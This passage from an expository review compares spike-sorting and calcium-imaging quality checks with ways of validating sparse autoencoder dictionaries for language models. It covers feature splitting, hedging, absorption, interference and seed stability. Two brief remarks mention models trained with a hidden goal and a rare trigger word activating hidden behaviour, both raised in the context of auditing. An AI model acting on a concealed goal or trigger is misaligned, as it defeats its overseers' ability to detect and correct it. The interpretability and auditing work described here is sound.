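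The major limit of this test is that the model neither computes nor uses the planted feature, so finding it would show only that the SAE can detect a direction with that strength, rate and duration. Adding the feature while the model runs would let later layers react to it, but those reactions would change the activations in unknown ways. Hybrid neurons have a similar weakness, because nearby real neurons do not respond to them.

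### Models with known internals

The nearest equivalent of a paired recording for language models is a network whose internal variables are known from its construction or its task. These networks differ in how much is known about those variables.

*Tracr* (2023) compiles human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so the programmer knows every step of the computation. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) tested an SAE-based method on four such transformers, which performed tasks such as reversing or sorting a list of up to six tokens. The method had to identify which parts of the attention heads contribute to the task, and it ranked them without error. This is good evidence that the method can locate a computation, but the test did not measure whether each latent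 matched a variable in the program, and each transformer did only one task. If the compiler gives every variable its own dimensions, there is also no superposition for an SAE to undo.

InterpBench is a collection of semi-synthetic transformers for testing whether an interpretability method finds the right circuit, meaning the parts of a network that carry out a task together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not consider it directly applicable to SAEs. A researcher can know which components take part in a computation without knowing which directions in their activations are the features.

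Small networks trained on simple tasks can supply some of those directions. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. They modelled each network's internal state as a sum of vectors, one for each combination of a number and its position. These sums explained 94% of the variance on average. When they replaced the real state with the sum, the network still gave the right output 99.97% of the time, so the sum contains nearly everything the network needs for its task.

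With 20 possible numbers and 6 positions, there are 120 such vectors in a state of 256 dimensions. They could be used to strictly test the directions of an SAE trained on these states, but the test would be easy because there are fewer features than dimensions. Zhang and McCoy also applied the approach to sentences with a fixed form, such as "the actor will see the chef". For three large language models, the sum explained more than 60% of the variance at the final full stop, so its vectors could serve as approximate ground truth for subjects, verbs and objects.

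Board games offer known variables that change over time. The moves and rules determine the board exactly, so a researcher who trains a transformer on game records knows at every token whether, for example, there is a knight on F3 (Korznikov and colleagues' example). This resembles the pipette's record of when a neuron fired. However, it does not show which direction in the activations, if any, represents the knight, and the model may not represent the board square by square. If an SAE has no latent for the knight, it might have missed a feature, or the model might represent the position differently. A supervised probe can help by showing whether the information can be read linearly from the activations.

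| Model | What the researcher knows | What a test can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled transformer | The full program and where each step happens | Whether a method finds the right components, and whether latents match the program's variables |
| InterpBench | The circuit for a task | Whether a method finds the right components |
| Network for number sequences | The content of each input, and approximate directions for it | Whether latents match those directions, without superposition |
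| Board-game transformer | The true board at every move | Whether latents track the board, if the model represents it that way |

Researchers can also test models they have trained to have a hidden goal, but these provide ground truth for the conclusion of an audit, not for individual features.

Among these models, board-game transformers are the most useful for testing temporal priors. A knight may stay on its square for many moves and then suddenly leave or be captured. The researcher knows exactly when this happens, and the model learned its representation of the knight in training rather than having one planted in it. If a latent for the knight stayed active after the knight had gone, and a probe confirmed that the model's activations reflected the change, this would show directly that the prior had made the feature last too long.

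## Recognising split, merged, missing and false units

A low recovery score does not show what went wrong. A sorter may have split a neuron's spikes between two units, merged them with another neuron's or never detected them. Sparse autoencoders make errors that look similar, but the causes often differ, so a remedy that works for neurons may not work for features.

### One neuron split into several units

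A sorter may put one neuron's spikes into separate units if the shape of those spikes varies, for example because the electrode moved or because spikes shrink during a rapid burst. Pachitariu and colleagues accept this error at first and correct it later. Kilosort4 starts with 200 clusters and repeatedly moves each spike to the cluster that contains most of its neighbours, which leaves fewer clusters but still too many. It then merges two clusters if the refractory test described earlier indicates a single neuron, or if their spikes do not form two distinct groups along the line that best separates them. Human curators rely mostly on the same two criteria.

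The refractory test can give strong evidence that one neuron has been split into two units. Suppose two units each fire 10 times a second for 1,000 seconds. If they are independent neurons, about 10,000 × 10 × 0.004 = 400 pairs of spikes will fall within 2 milliseconds of each other. If the recording contains only three such pairs, the units almost certainly come from one neuron.

The SAE counterpart is feature splitting, in which several latents divide up one concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for it in latents that represent the first letter of a token, using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. In one SAE, one latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase l and another on tokens starting with a capital L. To find splits systematically, they trained a probe on the single best latent for a letter, then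 on the best two, and so on. Where a letter was split, the extra latent typically raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1, so they counted any rise above 0.03 as a split. Splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

The refractory test doesn't transfer to these cases. The latents for l and L never fire on the same token, but neither do the latents for L and N, which represent different letters. Mutual exclusion indicates a single neuron only because a cell needs time to recover after a spike. Looking for two distinct groups wouldn't help either, because it would only confirm that capital and lowercase letters differ.

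Imaging software has a simpler check for duplicates. Pasarkar and colleagues reject a candidate cell if the cosine similarity between its outline and an accepted cell's outline exceeds a threshold, usually between 0.5 and 0.8. The same check would detect nearly identical latents. But if a latent for commas and a latent for question marks each combine a shared punctuation direction with an equally strong direction of their own, their similarity is only 0.5. A threshold low enough to detect this overlap might also reject latents for different concepts.

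Kilosort4's strategy of splitting too finely and then merging could still work for SAEs, but the criterion for merging would have to come from labelled examples or from the latents' effects on the model. Merging matters most when no general latent remains. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes punctuation splitting into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, although the model's behaviour may depend on the general category. A researcher who switched off only the comma latent could wrongly conclude that punctuation has little effect. *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that splitting gets worse as SAEs get larger.

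### Two neurons merged into one

A sorter may merge two neurons if their spikes look alike at the electrode. People make this mistake too. In a simulation from *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?*, an operator identified four clusters as single neurons, but one of them contained spikes from three neurons.

The usual warning sign that a unit merges two neurons is that it fires during its own refractory period. If two neurons each fire five times a second for 1,000 seconds, the merged unit will contain about 100 pairs of spikes less than 2 milliseconds apart, while a single neuron would have almost none. If each fires once every five seconds, the expected number of such pairs is 0.16, so the test would usually miss the merger.

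An SAE can make a related error when it has too few latents to give each feature its own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a latent may then represent one feature plus a small amount of others correlated with it. Suppose 25% of tokens are punctuation marks, including the 5% that are question marks. The model represents punctuation by a direction u and question marks by a perpendicular direction v, both with strength 1. A question mark then gives the activation u + v, and other punctuation marks give u.

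An SAE with one latent could use the direction u. It would miss v on 5% of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting the latent about 13 degrees towards v, so it contains 0.24 of v for every 1 of u, lowers the error to 0.038. The tilted latent reconstructs ordinary punctuation slightly worse but question marks considerably better. In the paper, the latent of a one-latent SAE trained on features with these rates also contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. A stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent this, because the tilted latent fires on the same tokens as the correct one. When two features rarely occurred together, the latent for one contained a negative amount of the other.

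One test for hedging in a real model used SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE was extended with 64 latents and trained further, and an unextended copy was given the same extra training for comparison. If an old latent had been covering part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent. This happened at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the effect was much stronger at 4,096 and below. In one case, a single added latent came to represent style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most represented "rel", an attribute used mainly to link to style sheets.

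A merged unit contains two sets of spikes, which a curator can try to separate again. A hedged latent may fire on mostly the right tokens and still have a direction contaminated by many other features, so it has no comparable sets of activations to separate. Checking for refractory violations doesn't transfer to SAEs either. Extending the SAE reveals hedging and partly repairs it, but this requires more training, and wider SAEs have other problems.

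### The wrong number of active latents

Hedging also occurs when an SAE has enough latents but can use too few of them at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, simulated 50 correlated features, with 11 active on average, and trained SAEs with different values of L0:

| L0 | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed several features |
| 11 | The SAE recovered the true features |
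| 18 | Some latents mixed features, but many were correct |

At an L0 of 5, the incorrect dictionary again had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than the true dictionary limited to the same number of active latents (4.88). Many papers nevertheless compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct at a given sparsity.

Even a slightly wrong L0 can make an SAE's latents less accurate. In a simulation with two active features on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE from the correct dictionary and set L0 to 1.8, and training moved the latents away from the true features. Correcting L0 later did not fully repair such damage. In the larger simulation, an SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training kept many incorrect latents, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 recovered the features.

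The true L0 of a language model is unknown, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between latents, since latents that mix the same features become more similar. In their simulations, this measure was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probes using only a few latents also worked best near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The Temporal and Persistent SAEs discussed earlier activated only about 20 latents per token on Gemma-2-2B, so they may mix correlated features regardless of their temporal prior.

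The 200 figure is a rough guide, not a count of active features. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the similarity measure was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. The Gemma Scope latents for first letters were cleanest at much lower L0s, 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 may therefore depend on the feature, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a single L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

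Using a threshold, as spike sorters can, may help here. A sorter can accept every spike that passes the threshold, so it doesn't need to find a fixed number at each moment. JumpReLU SAEs also use thresholds, and in the simulation their L0 stayed close to the true value over a wide range of penalty strengths.

### Overlapping spikes and absorbed features

When two neurons fire almost simultaneously, a sorter may miss one of the spikes or assign it to the wrong neuron. *How Do Spike Collisions Affect Spike Sorting Performance?* (Garcia, Buccino and Yger, 2022) tested this with simulated recordings that controlled how often neurons fired together. Template matching was more accurate than methods that look for dense clusters of spikes, but every sorter missed some synchronous spikes from neurons with similar signals. Such errors are especially harmful to studies of synchrony because they remove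 the events being studied.

Feature absorption looks similar. A latent for a specific concept fires, and the latent for a more general concept fails to fire although the general concept is present. The punctuation example shows why. Suppose the SAE now has two latents, enough for both features. It can represent them separately, or it can combine both directions in the question-mark latent:

| | Ordinary punctuation (20% of tokens) | Question mark (5% of tokens) | Average total activity |
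|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions, u and v | Punctuation latent 1 | Punctuation latent 1, question latent 1 | 0.30 |
| Absorption, with u and (u + v)/√2 | Punctuation latent 1 | Question latent 1.41 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the second has less total activity and so a lower sparsity penalty. Its punctuation latent fires only on punctuation, but it misses every question mark, so its recall is 20/25 = 0.80. The encoder causes these misses by computing ReLU(u·x − v·x), which is 1 for ordinary punctuation and 0 for a question mark.

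*A is for Absorption* proves that partial absorption also lowers the penalty. Let the question latent's direction be v + δu, where δ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. The average total activity is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of tokens with both features and p₁₀ the share with only the general one. The total falls as δ rises. If the SAE must keep its directions at length one, 2 − δ becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls. TopK SAEs have no activity penalty, but they have a similar incentive, because absorption frees one of their k places for another latent.

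The paper found a clear example in Gemma-2-2B, where a latent for tokens that start with S had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to a probe for the letter S as the main latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Removing the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but removing only the part of it without the S direction had no significant effect. The model was therefore using information about the first letter that someone observing only the main latent would have missed.

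Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and more often in wider SAEs and those with a lower L0. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 in a broad comparison of dictionaries. The original measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main latent is inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. It would miss the partial absorption seen in a simulation where the general feature varied in strength, and its latent dropped from 1 to 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures partial absorption too, and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

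Kilosort separates overlapping spikes by matching pursuit, repeatedly subtracting the best-matching template, but this would not fix absorption. Given a question mark, matching pursuit would choose the combined latent first, because its match is 1.41 and the punctuation latent's is 1. Subtracting the combined latent would leave nothing, so the search would never find the punctuation latent. Subtraction works when events overlap and the templates are right, but in absorption the dictionary contains the wrong direction.

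Fixing absorption therefore requires changing how the SAE learns. *Tree SAE* arranges latents in a hierarchy, and *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty when several latents share one feature. Researchers can detect absorption by comparing a latent with a supervised probe, but this requires labelled examples of the concept.

### Choosing between splitting and merging

Changing the size of an SAE exchanges one error for another. *Feature Hedging* compares the two:

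| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Pressure for sparsity |
| Relation between the features | Any correlation | One occurs only with the other |
| Gets worse in | Narrower SAEs | Wider SAEs |
| Effect on the general latent | Includes part of the specific feature | Stops firing when the specific feature is present |

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring their first few latents to reconstruct activations on their own. A gap in a general latent would then increase the error of this small group. But a small group is in effect a narrow SAE, so it hedges. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two errors can partly cancel. In the paper, giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one produced better results than a standard or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on several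 tests, although neither error disappeared.

Spike sorters also have to choose between splitting too finely and merging too much. One reason to start by splitting too finely is that merging two clean units only requires combining their lists of spikes, while separating a merged unit requires deciding again where each spike came from. The choice depends on the later analysis too, since splits would mislead someone counting neurons, while contamination is the greater problem for someone studying whether neurons fluctuate together. *Five key factors determining pairwise correlations in visual cortex* found higher correlations between poorly isolated neurons, and suggests that both units had picked up spikes from the same background activity. For that analysis, it is safer to lose some real spikes than to include spikes from other neurons.

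Choosing an SAE's L0 involves a similar trade-off. In both Gemma Scope and *SynthSAEBench*, a lower L0 gave latents higher precision but lower recall. A researcher who wants to find every occurrence of a concept may accept more false alarms, or may read several split latents together. Steering requires cleaner directions, because increasing a mixed latent pushes the model towards several concepts, possibly in combinations that never occur in text.

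Merging two neural units is correct if one neuron produced all their spikes. There may be no comparable fact that settles whether "starts with L" should be one latent or two, and *A is for Absorption* says either could be more useful depending on the context. The *SharedSAE* dictionary contains two latents for "United". Other researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of the first and split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

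The same doubt affects absorption rates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that these rates compare latents with supervised probes, not with the model's own units. A dictionary can differ from the list of features that generated the data and still describe the model correctly. If the model stores the first letter of "short" as part of that word, a latent that does the same is accurate, though inconvenient for someone searching for the letter S. Choosing a level of detail therefore requires a question about the model's behaviour, such as which latents someone must change to alter its spelling.

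### Activity from a neighbour

In calcium imaging, software may assign one cell's glow to a neighbour, creating a false transient, which is an apparent burst of activity in a silent cell. *Detecting and correcting false transients in calcium imaging* (2022) found that popular algorithms often made this error, affecting 10 to 20% of transients. In one recording from the hippocampus, correcting the errors reduced the number of identified place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location, by 15%. It also moved 19% of the estimated locations by more than 10 centimetres.

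These errors arise when the software has an inaccurate outline for a cell, or no outline at all. Suppose cell A covers pixels 1 and 2, cell B covers pixels 2 and 3, and the software has an outline only for A. When B glows with strength 1 and A is silent, the pixels read (0, 1, 1). The best fit using A alone gives A a strength of 0.5. Adding B's outline to the model reduces A's strength to zero. The raw frame also gives evidence of the error, because real activity in A would have brightened pixel 1.

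Active cells in the recordings of *Network instability dynamics drive a transient bursting period in the developing hippocampus* brighten in a ring, so its method looks for changes that match the cell's own ring instead of averaging over the whole region. *Fos ensembles encode and shape stable spatial maps in the hippocampus* checks for false transients using the fact that noise can lower brightness as well as raise it. If a trace contains 4,000 upward transients of a given size and length but only 2 downward ones, noise probably explains about 2 of the 4,000, or 0.05%. The study accepts transients when this estimate is below 0.1%. However, a neighbouring cell's glow adds light, so the false transients it causes can pass this check.

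The counterpart in a language model is interference between features whose directions are not perpendicular. In *SynthSAEBench*, an active feature with a strength of 4.5 shifts the measurement along another feature's direction up or down by roughly 4.5/√768 = 0.16. Together, the 34 or so active features produce noise with a standard deviation of about √34 × 0.16, or nearly 1.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the feature has a strength of 4.5, and its latent fires above 3. The latent detects 93% of true occurrences and fires falsely on 0.13% of samples. These false firings hardly matter for a feature present on 5% of samples, but for one present on 0.05%, there are about three for every true firing. A trained encoder can remove some of this interference, but weak features remain difficult to detect. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths more variable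 in *SynthSAEBench*, F1 fell for every type of SAE because weak activity was hard to distinguish from interference.

Checking for a ring or another spatial pattern does not transfer to language models, because a feature's direction can involve every coordinate of the activation. Modelling the neighbour transfers only if the neighbour has a latent. The check based on downward transients might work better for features than for cells, because interference can be negative. A researcher could count the large negative projections onto a latent's direction, before ReLU removes them, and use the count to estimate how many large positive ones are false. This assumes that positive and negative overlaps are equally common, which may not hold for related concepts with similar directions.

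### Neurons and features that are rarely active

Some neurons fire so rarely that a sorter never detects them, even when they are close to the electrode. A neuron that fires once every ten minutes produces only six spikes in an hour, too few to form a clear cluster. Longer recordings help. Pachitariu and colleagues also suggest looking at what remains after subtracting the identified spikes, since this can contain missed units.

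SAEs also tend to miss rare features, as the earlier simulations showed. *Feature Hedging* shows where a missing feature's signal can go. In one experiment, an SAE had a single latent for two independent features. The latent learned the more common feature correctly, while the other, present on 20% of samples, appeared in the constant vector b with a strength of 0.2. Every reconstruction therefore included a small amount of the second feature, even when it was absent from the input. For a feature found on one token in a million, the constant would contain almost none of it, and nearly all its signal would remain in the reconstruction error.

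Searching the SAE error is therefore a reasonable counterpart to searching the remainder of a recording, but the error is harder to interpret because it may also include nonlinear structure that no additional latent could represent.

Collecting more data may work better for language models than for brains. *Sparse but Wrong* trained each of its main SAEs on 500 million tokens, and a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear only about 50 times in that data. Someone who suspects that the feature exists can write thousands of passages that should activate it, while a neuroscientist often doesn't know what would make a quiet neuron fire. Researchers still have to rely on more ordinary text and on the reconstruction error to find features that nobody suspects.

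### Drift and updated models

Kilosort4 corrects a recording for probe movement before sorting it. One movement shifts many neurons in a related way, so the software can estimate the movement from their spikes together.

Tracking the same cells over days is a similar problem. For *Neural activity ramps in frontal cortex signal extended motivation during learning*, researchers checked every imaged cell by hand, then used their own scripts and existing software to match cells between sessions. A cell's position and outline help identify it, but two nearby cells can still be confused.

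For language models, the corresponding question is whether an old dictionary still works after developers fine-tune or update the model. Drift correction offers little help, because training could rotate some feature directions, leave others alone and add new ones. But matching is easier than in the brain, because researchers can run the same text through both versions and compare each latent's activations token by token.

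*SharedSAE* provides some evidence that latents can keep their meaning. It trained one set of latents on four base models of about a billion parameters, including Llama 3.2 1B, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. It then froze the latents and their descriptions and trained a new encoder and decoder for the instruction-tuned version of Llama. These explained 100.6% as much variance as an SAE trained only for that model.

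The results for individual latents are also encouraging. The median correlation between a latent's activity in the new model and in the original models was 0.79, and about 31 of the 50 tokens that activated it most were the same. Scores for latents' effects on the output were less consistent, with an average correlation of only 0.48 among the four original models. The same latent may therefore be active in similar contexts in two models but affect their outputs somewhat differently.

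This experiment does not test the simplest practice, applying an old SAE unchanged to an updated model. The new encoder and decoder could compensate for changes in the model's directions, and the experiment included only one instruction-tuned model. Before reusing an SAE unchanged, a researcher should at least compare its latents on the same text in both models and retest the latents' descriptions on the updated model.

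Even a successful match leaves out anything that fine-tuning added. A frozen dictionary has no latent for a new concept, and explained variance will barely change if the concept is rare. A crosscoder trained on both models can give the concept its own latent, active mainly in the updated model.

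## Checking a dictionary when the true features are unknown

Neuroscientists who record from a living brain normally have no list of true spikes to compare with their units, just as nobody has a list of the true features of a large language model. They rely instead on indirect checks. They look for firing patterns that no neuron could produce, compare the results of several methods, ask what the same analysis would find by chance, and calculate quality scores. Interpretability researchers can borrow most of these checks directly, but they need a substitute for the check on impossible firing patterns.

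### Spikes that are too close together

Refractory violations, meaning spikes less than about 2 milliseconds apart, are the usual sign of a merged unit. The number of these violations also gives an estimate of how many of the unit's spikes are false, as Vincent and Economo (2024), in *Assessing Cross-Contamination in Spike-Sorted Electrophysiology Data*, show. Suppose a unit fires f times per second, and a share F of its spikes comes from one other neuron. A false spike causes a violation if it falls within τ seconds before or after a true one, where τ is the refractory period. There are (1 − F)f true spikes and Ff false ones per second, so the number of violations per spike is

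v = 2τf F(1 − F)

and solving for F gives

F = ½ (1 − √(1 − 2v/(τf)))

Many laboratories accept any unit with a violation rate below a fixed limit, typically between 0.1% and 1%. With τ = 2.5 milliseconds, a violation rate of 0.5% can mean very different things:

| Firing rate of the unit | Estimated share of false spikes |
|---|---|
| 20 per second | 5% |
| 8 per second | 15% |
| 4 per second | 50% |

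In a slow unit, a false spike rarely lands close to a true one, so even a few violations imply heavy contamination.

The formula assumes that the two neurons fire independently. It overestimates the contamination if they tend to fire together and underestimates it if they tend to fire at different times. Violations are also rare, so the estimates are noisy. When Vincent and Economo simulated ten-minute recordings, the estimate for a single unit was typically off by 13 percentage points, while the median over 1,000 units was off by 3. In 12 public data sets, they estimated median contamination at between 3% and 50%. Rey and colleagues point out that a unit without violations may still combine several neurons.

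The length of the refractory period varies between types of neuron, so *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* introduces a test that tries many lengths, from 0.5 to 10 milliseconds in the version that *Power Pixels* uses. A unit passes if at least one of these lengths gives 90% confidence that less than 10% of its spikes are false.

Refractory violations are useful because they can reveal errors even when other measures improve. *A Model-Based Spike Sorting Algorithm for Removing Correlation Artifacts in Multi-Neuron Recordings* compared a new sorting method with clustering on 293 cells. The new method found more spikes for every cell and nearly eliminated a known error in the correlations between cells. But violations increased in many cells, so some of the extra spikes were probably false.

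The check stops working if someone optimises for it. Suppose a unit fires 8 times a second for ten minutes, giving 4,800 spikes, and has 24 violations. About 700 of the spikes are false. Deleting the false spike from each violating pair would remove every violation but reduce the share of false spikes only from 14.6% to 14.2%. Vincent and Economo warn against this kind of cleaning for that reason.

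### Looking for a law that features obey

A comparable law for language models would have to hold for every true feature and fail for at least some wrong latents. No such law is known. Non-negativity does not qualify, because an SAE makes every latent non-negative, correct or not. The direction of computation does not qualify either. In a model that writes from left to right, the activation at one token cannot depend on later tokens. This rule is as strict as the refractory period, but it holds for anything computed from the activation, including a meaningless latent.

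A researcher's label for a latent is easier to contradict than the latent itself. If the label is "token starts with S", the latent should not fire on "table". If the label is "this sentence will end in a question mark", the latent can reflect at most a prediction, because the model has not yet read the end of the sentence. Each label implies constraints on the latent, and a violation is evidence against the label but not necessarily against the latent.

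*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested labels in this way. Earlier studies had labeled latents "reasoning features" if they were much more active on worked solutions than on other text. But worked solutions contain more words like "wait" and "therefore", so this procedure would also select a latent that only detects those words.

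Ma and colleagues selected 100 candidate reasoning latents in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. They found the words that activated each candidate most strongly and inserted three of them into ordinary text that contained no reasoning. A latent for reasoning should hardly respond to these words, yet for between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each combination, average activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations.

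That range includes weak responses. In the main results, 23 to 66% of candidates had a large response, meaning at least 0.8 standard deviations. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each latent by its strongest response, which makes a response easier to find. Even so, many of these latents would have been poor evidence that a model was reasoning.

They then examined 248 of the candidates that had not responded to inserted words. For each latent, they had the language model Gemini 3 Pro propose what it detects and write two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activated the latent to at least half its maximum, and paraphrases of real reasoning on which activation fell below a twentieth of that maximum. This procedure classified none of the latents as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or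 to the formal style of textbook problems.

The counterexamples show that "reasoning" is too broad a label for these latents. Because Gemini searched for exceptions for up to ten rounds, they don't measure how often the label would be wrong in ordinary use. A positive control, such as a latent for French tested on text in known languages, would make the result easier to interpret. If that latent also failed the test, the criteria would be too strict.

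Ma and colleagues also offer an explanation for why SAEs might be biased toward such cues. Suppose every reasoning step includes one cue direction with strength 1. Each step also includes content that varies from step to step, with a total strength of 1 spread over 100 perpendicular directions, so each direction typically has a strength of only 0.1. An activity penalty of λ = 0.4 subtracts 0.2 from every strength and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, but at most about 5% of the squared length of the varied content remains, even with a perfect dictionary. A latent for the cue could therefore be accurate while the reasoning is spread too thinly for any one latent to represent.

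### Agreement between spike sorters

If two sorters with different algorithms find the same unit, it is less likely to be an error. The agreement between two units is the number of spikes they share divided by the number of distinct spikes across the two units. This is the accuracy score used for known neurons, with the second unit in place of the neuron. Garcia and colleagues count spikes as shared if they fall within 0.4 milliseconds of each other. A unit with 1,000 spikes and another with 800 have an agreement of 0.5 if they share 600.

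Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting*, ran six sorters on 15 minutes of recording from a mouse and treated units as the same if their agreement was at least 0.5. The sorters reported between 187 and 628 units each, and all six agreed on just 33. Buccino and colleagues compare this with a total of 2,031 units, which overstates the disagreement because the total adds up all six outputs and so counts a neuron found by every sorter six times. The six could have agreed on at most 187 units, the smallest number any sorter reported, and 33 is still only 18% of that.

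They then repeated the comparison on a simulated recording with 250 known neurons. Kilosort2 detected 245 of them well but also reported 147 false units, only 4 of which matched a unit from another sorter. Each of the other sorters also had at most 4 false units that another sorter found. Signal strength was a poor way to identify Kilosort2's false units because many of them appeared to have strong signals.

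Requiring agreement also discards some real neurons, especially when comparing only a few sorters. The best pair, Kilosort2 and IronClust, correctly identified 96% of the false units and 95% of the real ones. Other pairs rejected more real units.

Two experts inspected Kilosort2's units from the mouse recording by hand. Of the units that another sorter had also found, 85% matched the first expert's selection and 90% matched the second's. Of the units that only Kilosort2 had found, 19% and 24% did. Both experts started from Kilosort2's output, so the comparison is not fully independent, but it supports the result from the simulation.

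### Repeating an analysis from new starting points

Running one method several times is another way to test its results. Independent component analysis usually starts from a random guess and can stop at a poor solution. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, recommends running the analysis from many starting points to detect this, and on resampled or separate data to check whether a component depends on the particular sample.

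Icasso, a tool that brain-imaging researchers often use, automates both tests. It runs the analysis repeatedly and groups similar components from different runs, measuring similarity by the absolute value of their correlation. It then gives each group a stability index:

I_q = average similarity within the group − average similarity to components outside it

If a component's copies have an average correlation of 0.95 with one another and 0.10 with everything else, the index is 0.85. *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder* used 20 runs and cited earlier work that treats an index above 0.8 as reliable. *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* changed only the starting point between runs. *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome* also resampled the 1,084 people in its data, so a component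 that depended on a few of them would have looked unstable.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied the first of these tests to SAEs. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder direction and its decoder direction both matched it to the same latent in the second SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared 42% of them. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

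Unshared latents can be meaningful. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal text, and a description of it predicted its activity with a score of 0.91, although its closest counterpart had a similarity of 0.27. Each training run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap decreased with larger dictionaries and increased with longer training, and that ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK ones.

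### Unstable latents in a stable space

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other SAEs. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. Most latents reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The overlap was higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, perhaps because the dictionary was smaller or the model was different. The rule for matching latents probably matters less, since one-to-one matching and nearest matching gave nearly the same result in each paper.

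Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones. Their descriptions mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents hardly affected reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

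Unstable latents may still matter to an auditor, because the measurements are averages over ordinary text, where any rare latent has little effect. If a single unusual word triggers hidden behaviour, a latent for that word would fire rarely and respond to surface form, like a typical unstable latent.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different SAEs often cover the same region of activation space but divide it differently. Suppose one SAE has three latents along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a second has latents along (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Each set consists of perpendicular unit vectors, and both sets span the same space. But the highest cosine similarity between latents from different SAEs is 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7, no latents would count as shared.

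Their measurements partly support this explanation. The unstable latents occupied a smaller region than the stable ones, and the region found with one seed also fitted the unstable latents from other seeds. However, the region's effective rank was about 60% of the number of dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of an unrelated vector, so some overlap is expected by chance. A classifier that identified unstable latents from their directions in one SAE also worked nearly as well on another, with an F1 of roughly 0.7, which is harder to explain by chance.

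### How the amount of training data affects agreement

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference with as little as a twentieth of the data, but individual latents needed much more data to stabilize. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

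More data might raise the 29%, but probably not to 100%. A baseline for interpreting it would be the overlap between two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens with different seeds, which could be well below 50%.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree if four conditions hold:

1. Both runs minimise the same objective on the same kind of data.
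2. Their average losses on the training samples approach the true average as the data grow.
3. Training finds the best solution, not merely a good one.
4. All of the best solutions contain the same directions, apart from their order.

More data helps with the second condition and may help with the third, but it cannot help with the fourth, which is the identifiability problem again. Even if all four conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the SAEs agree with each other, not that they match the model's features.

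### When every method makes the same mistake

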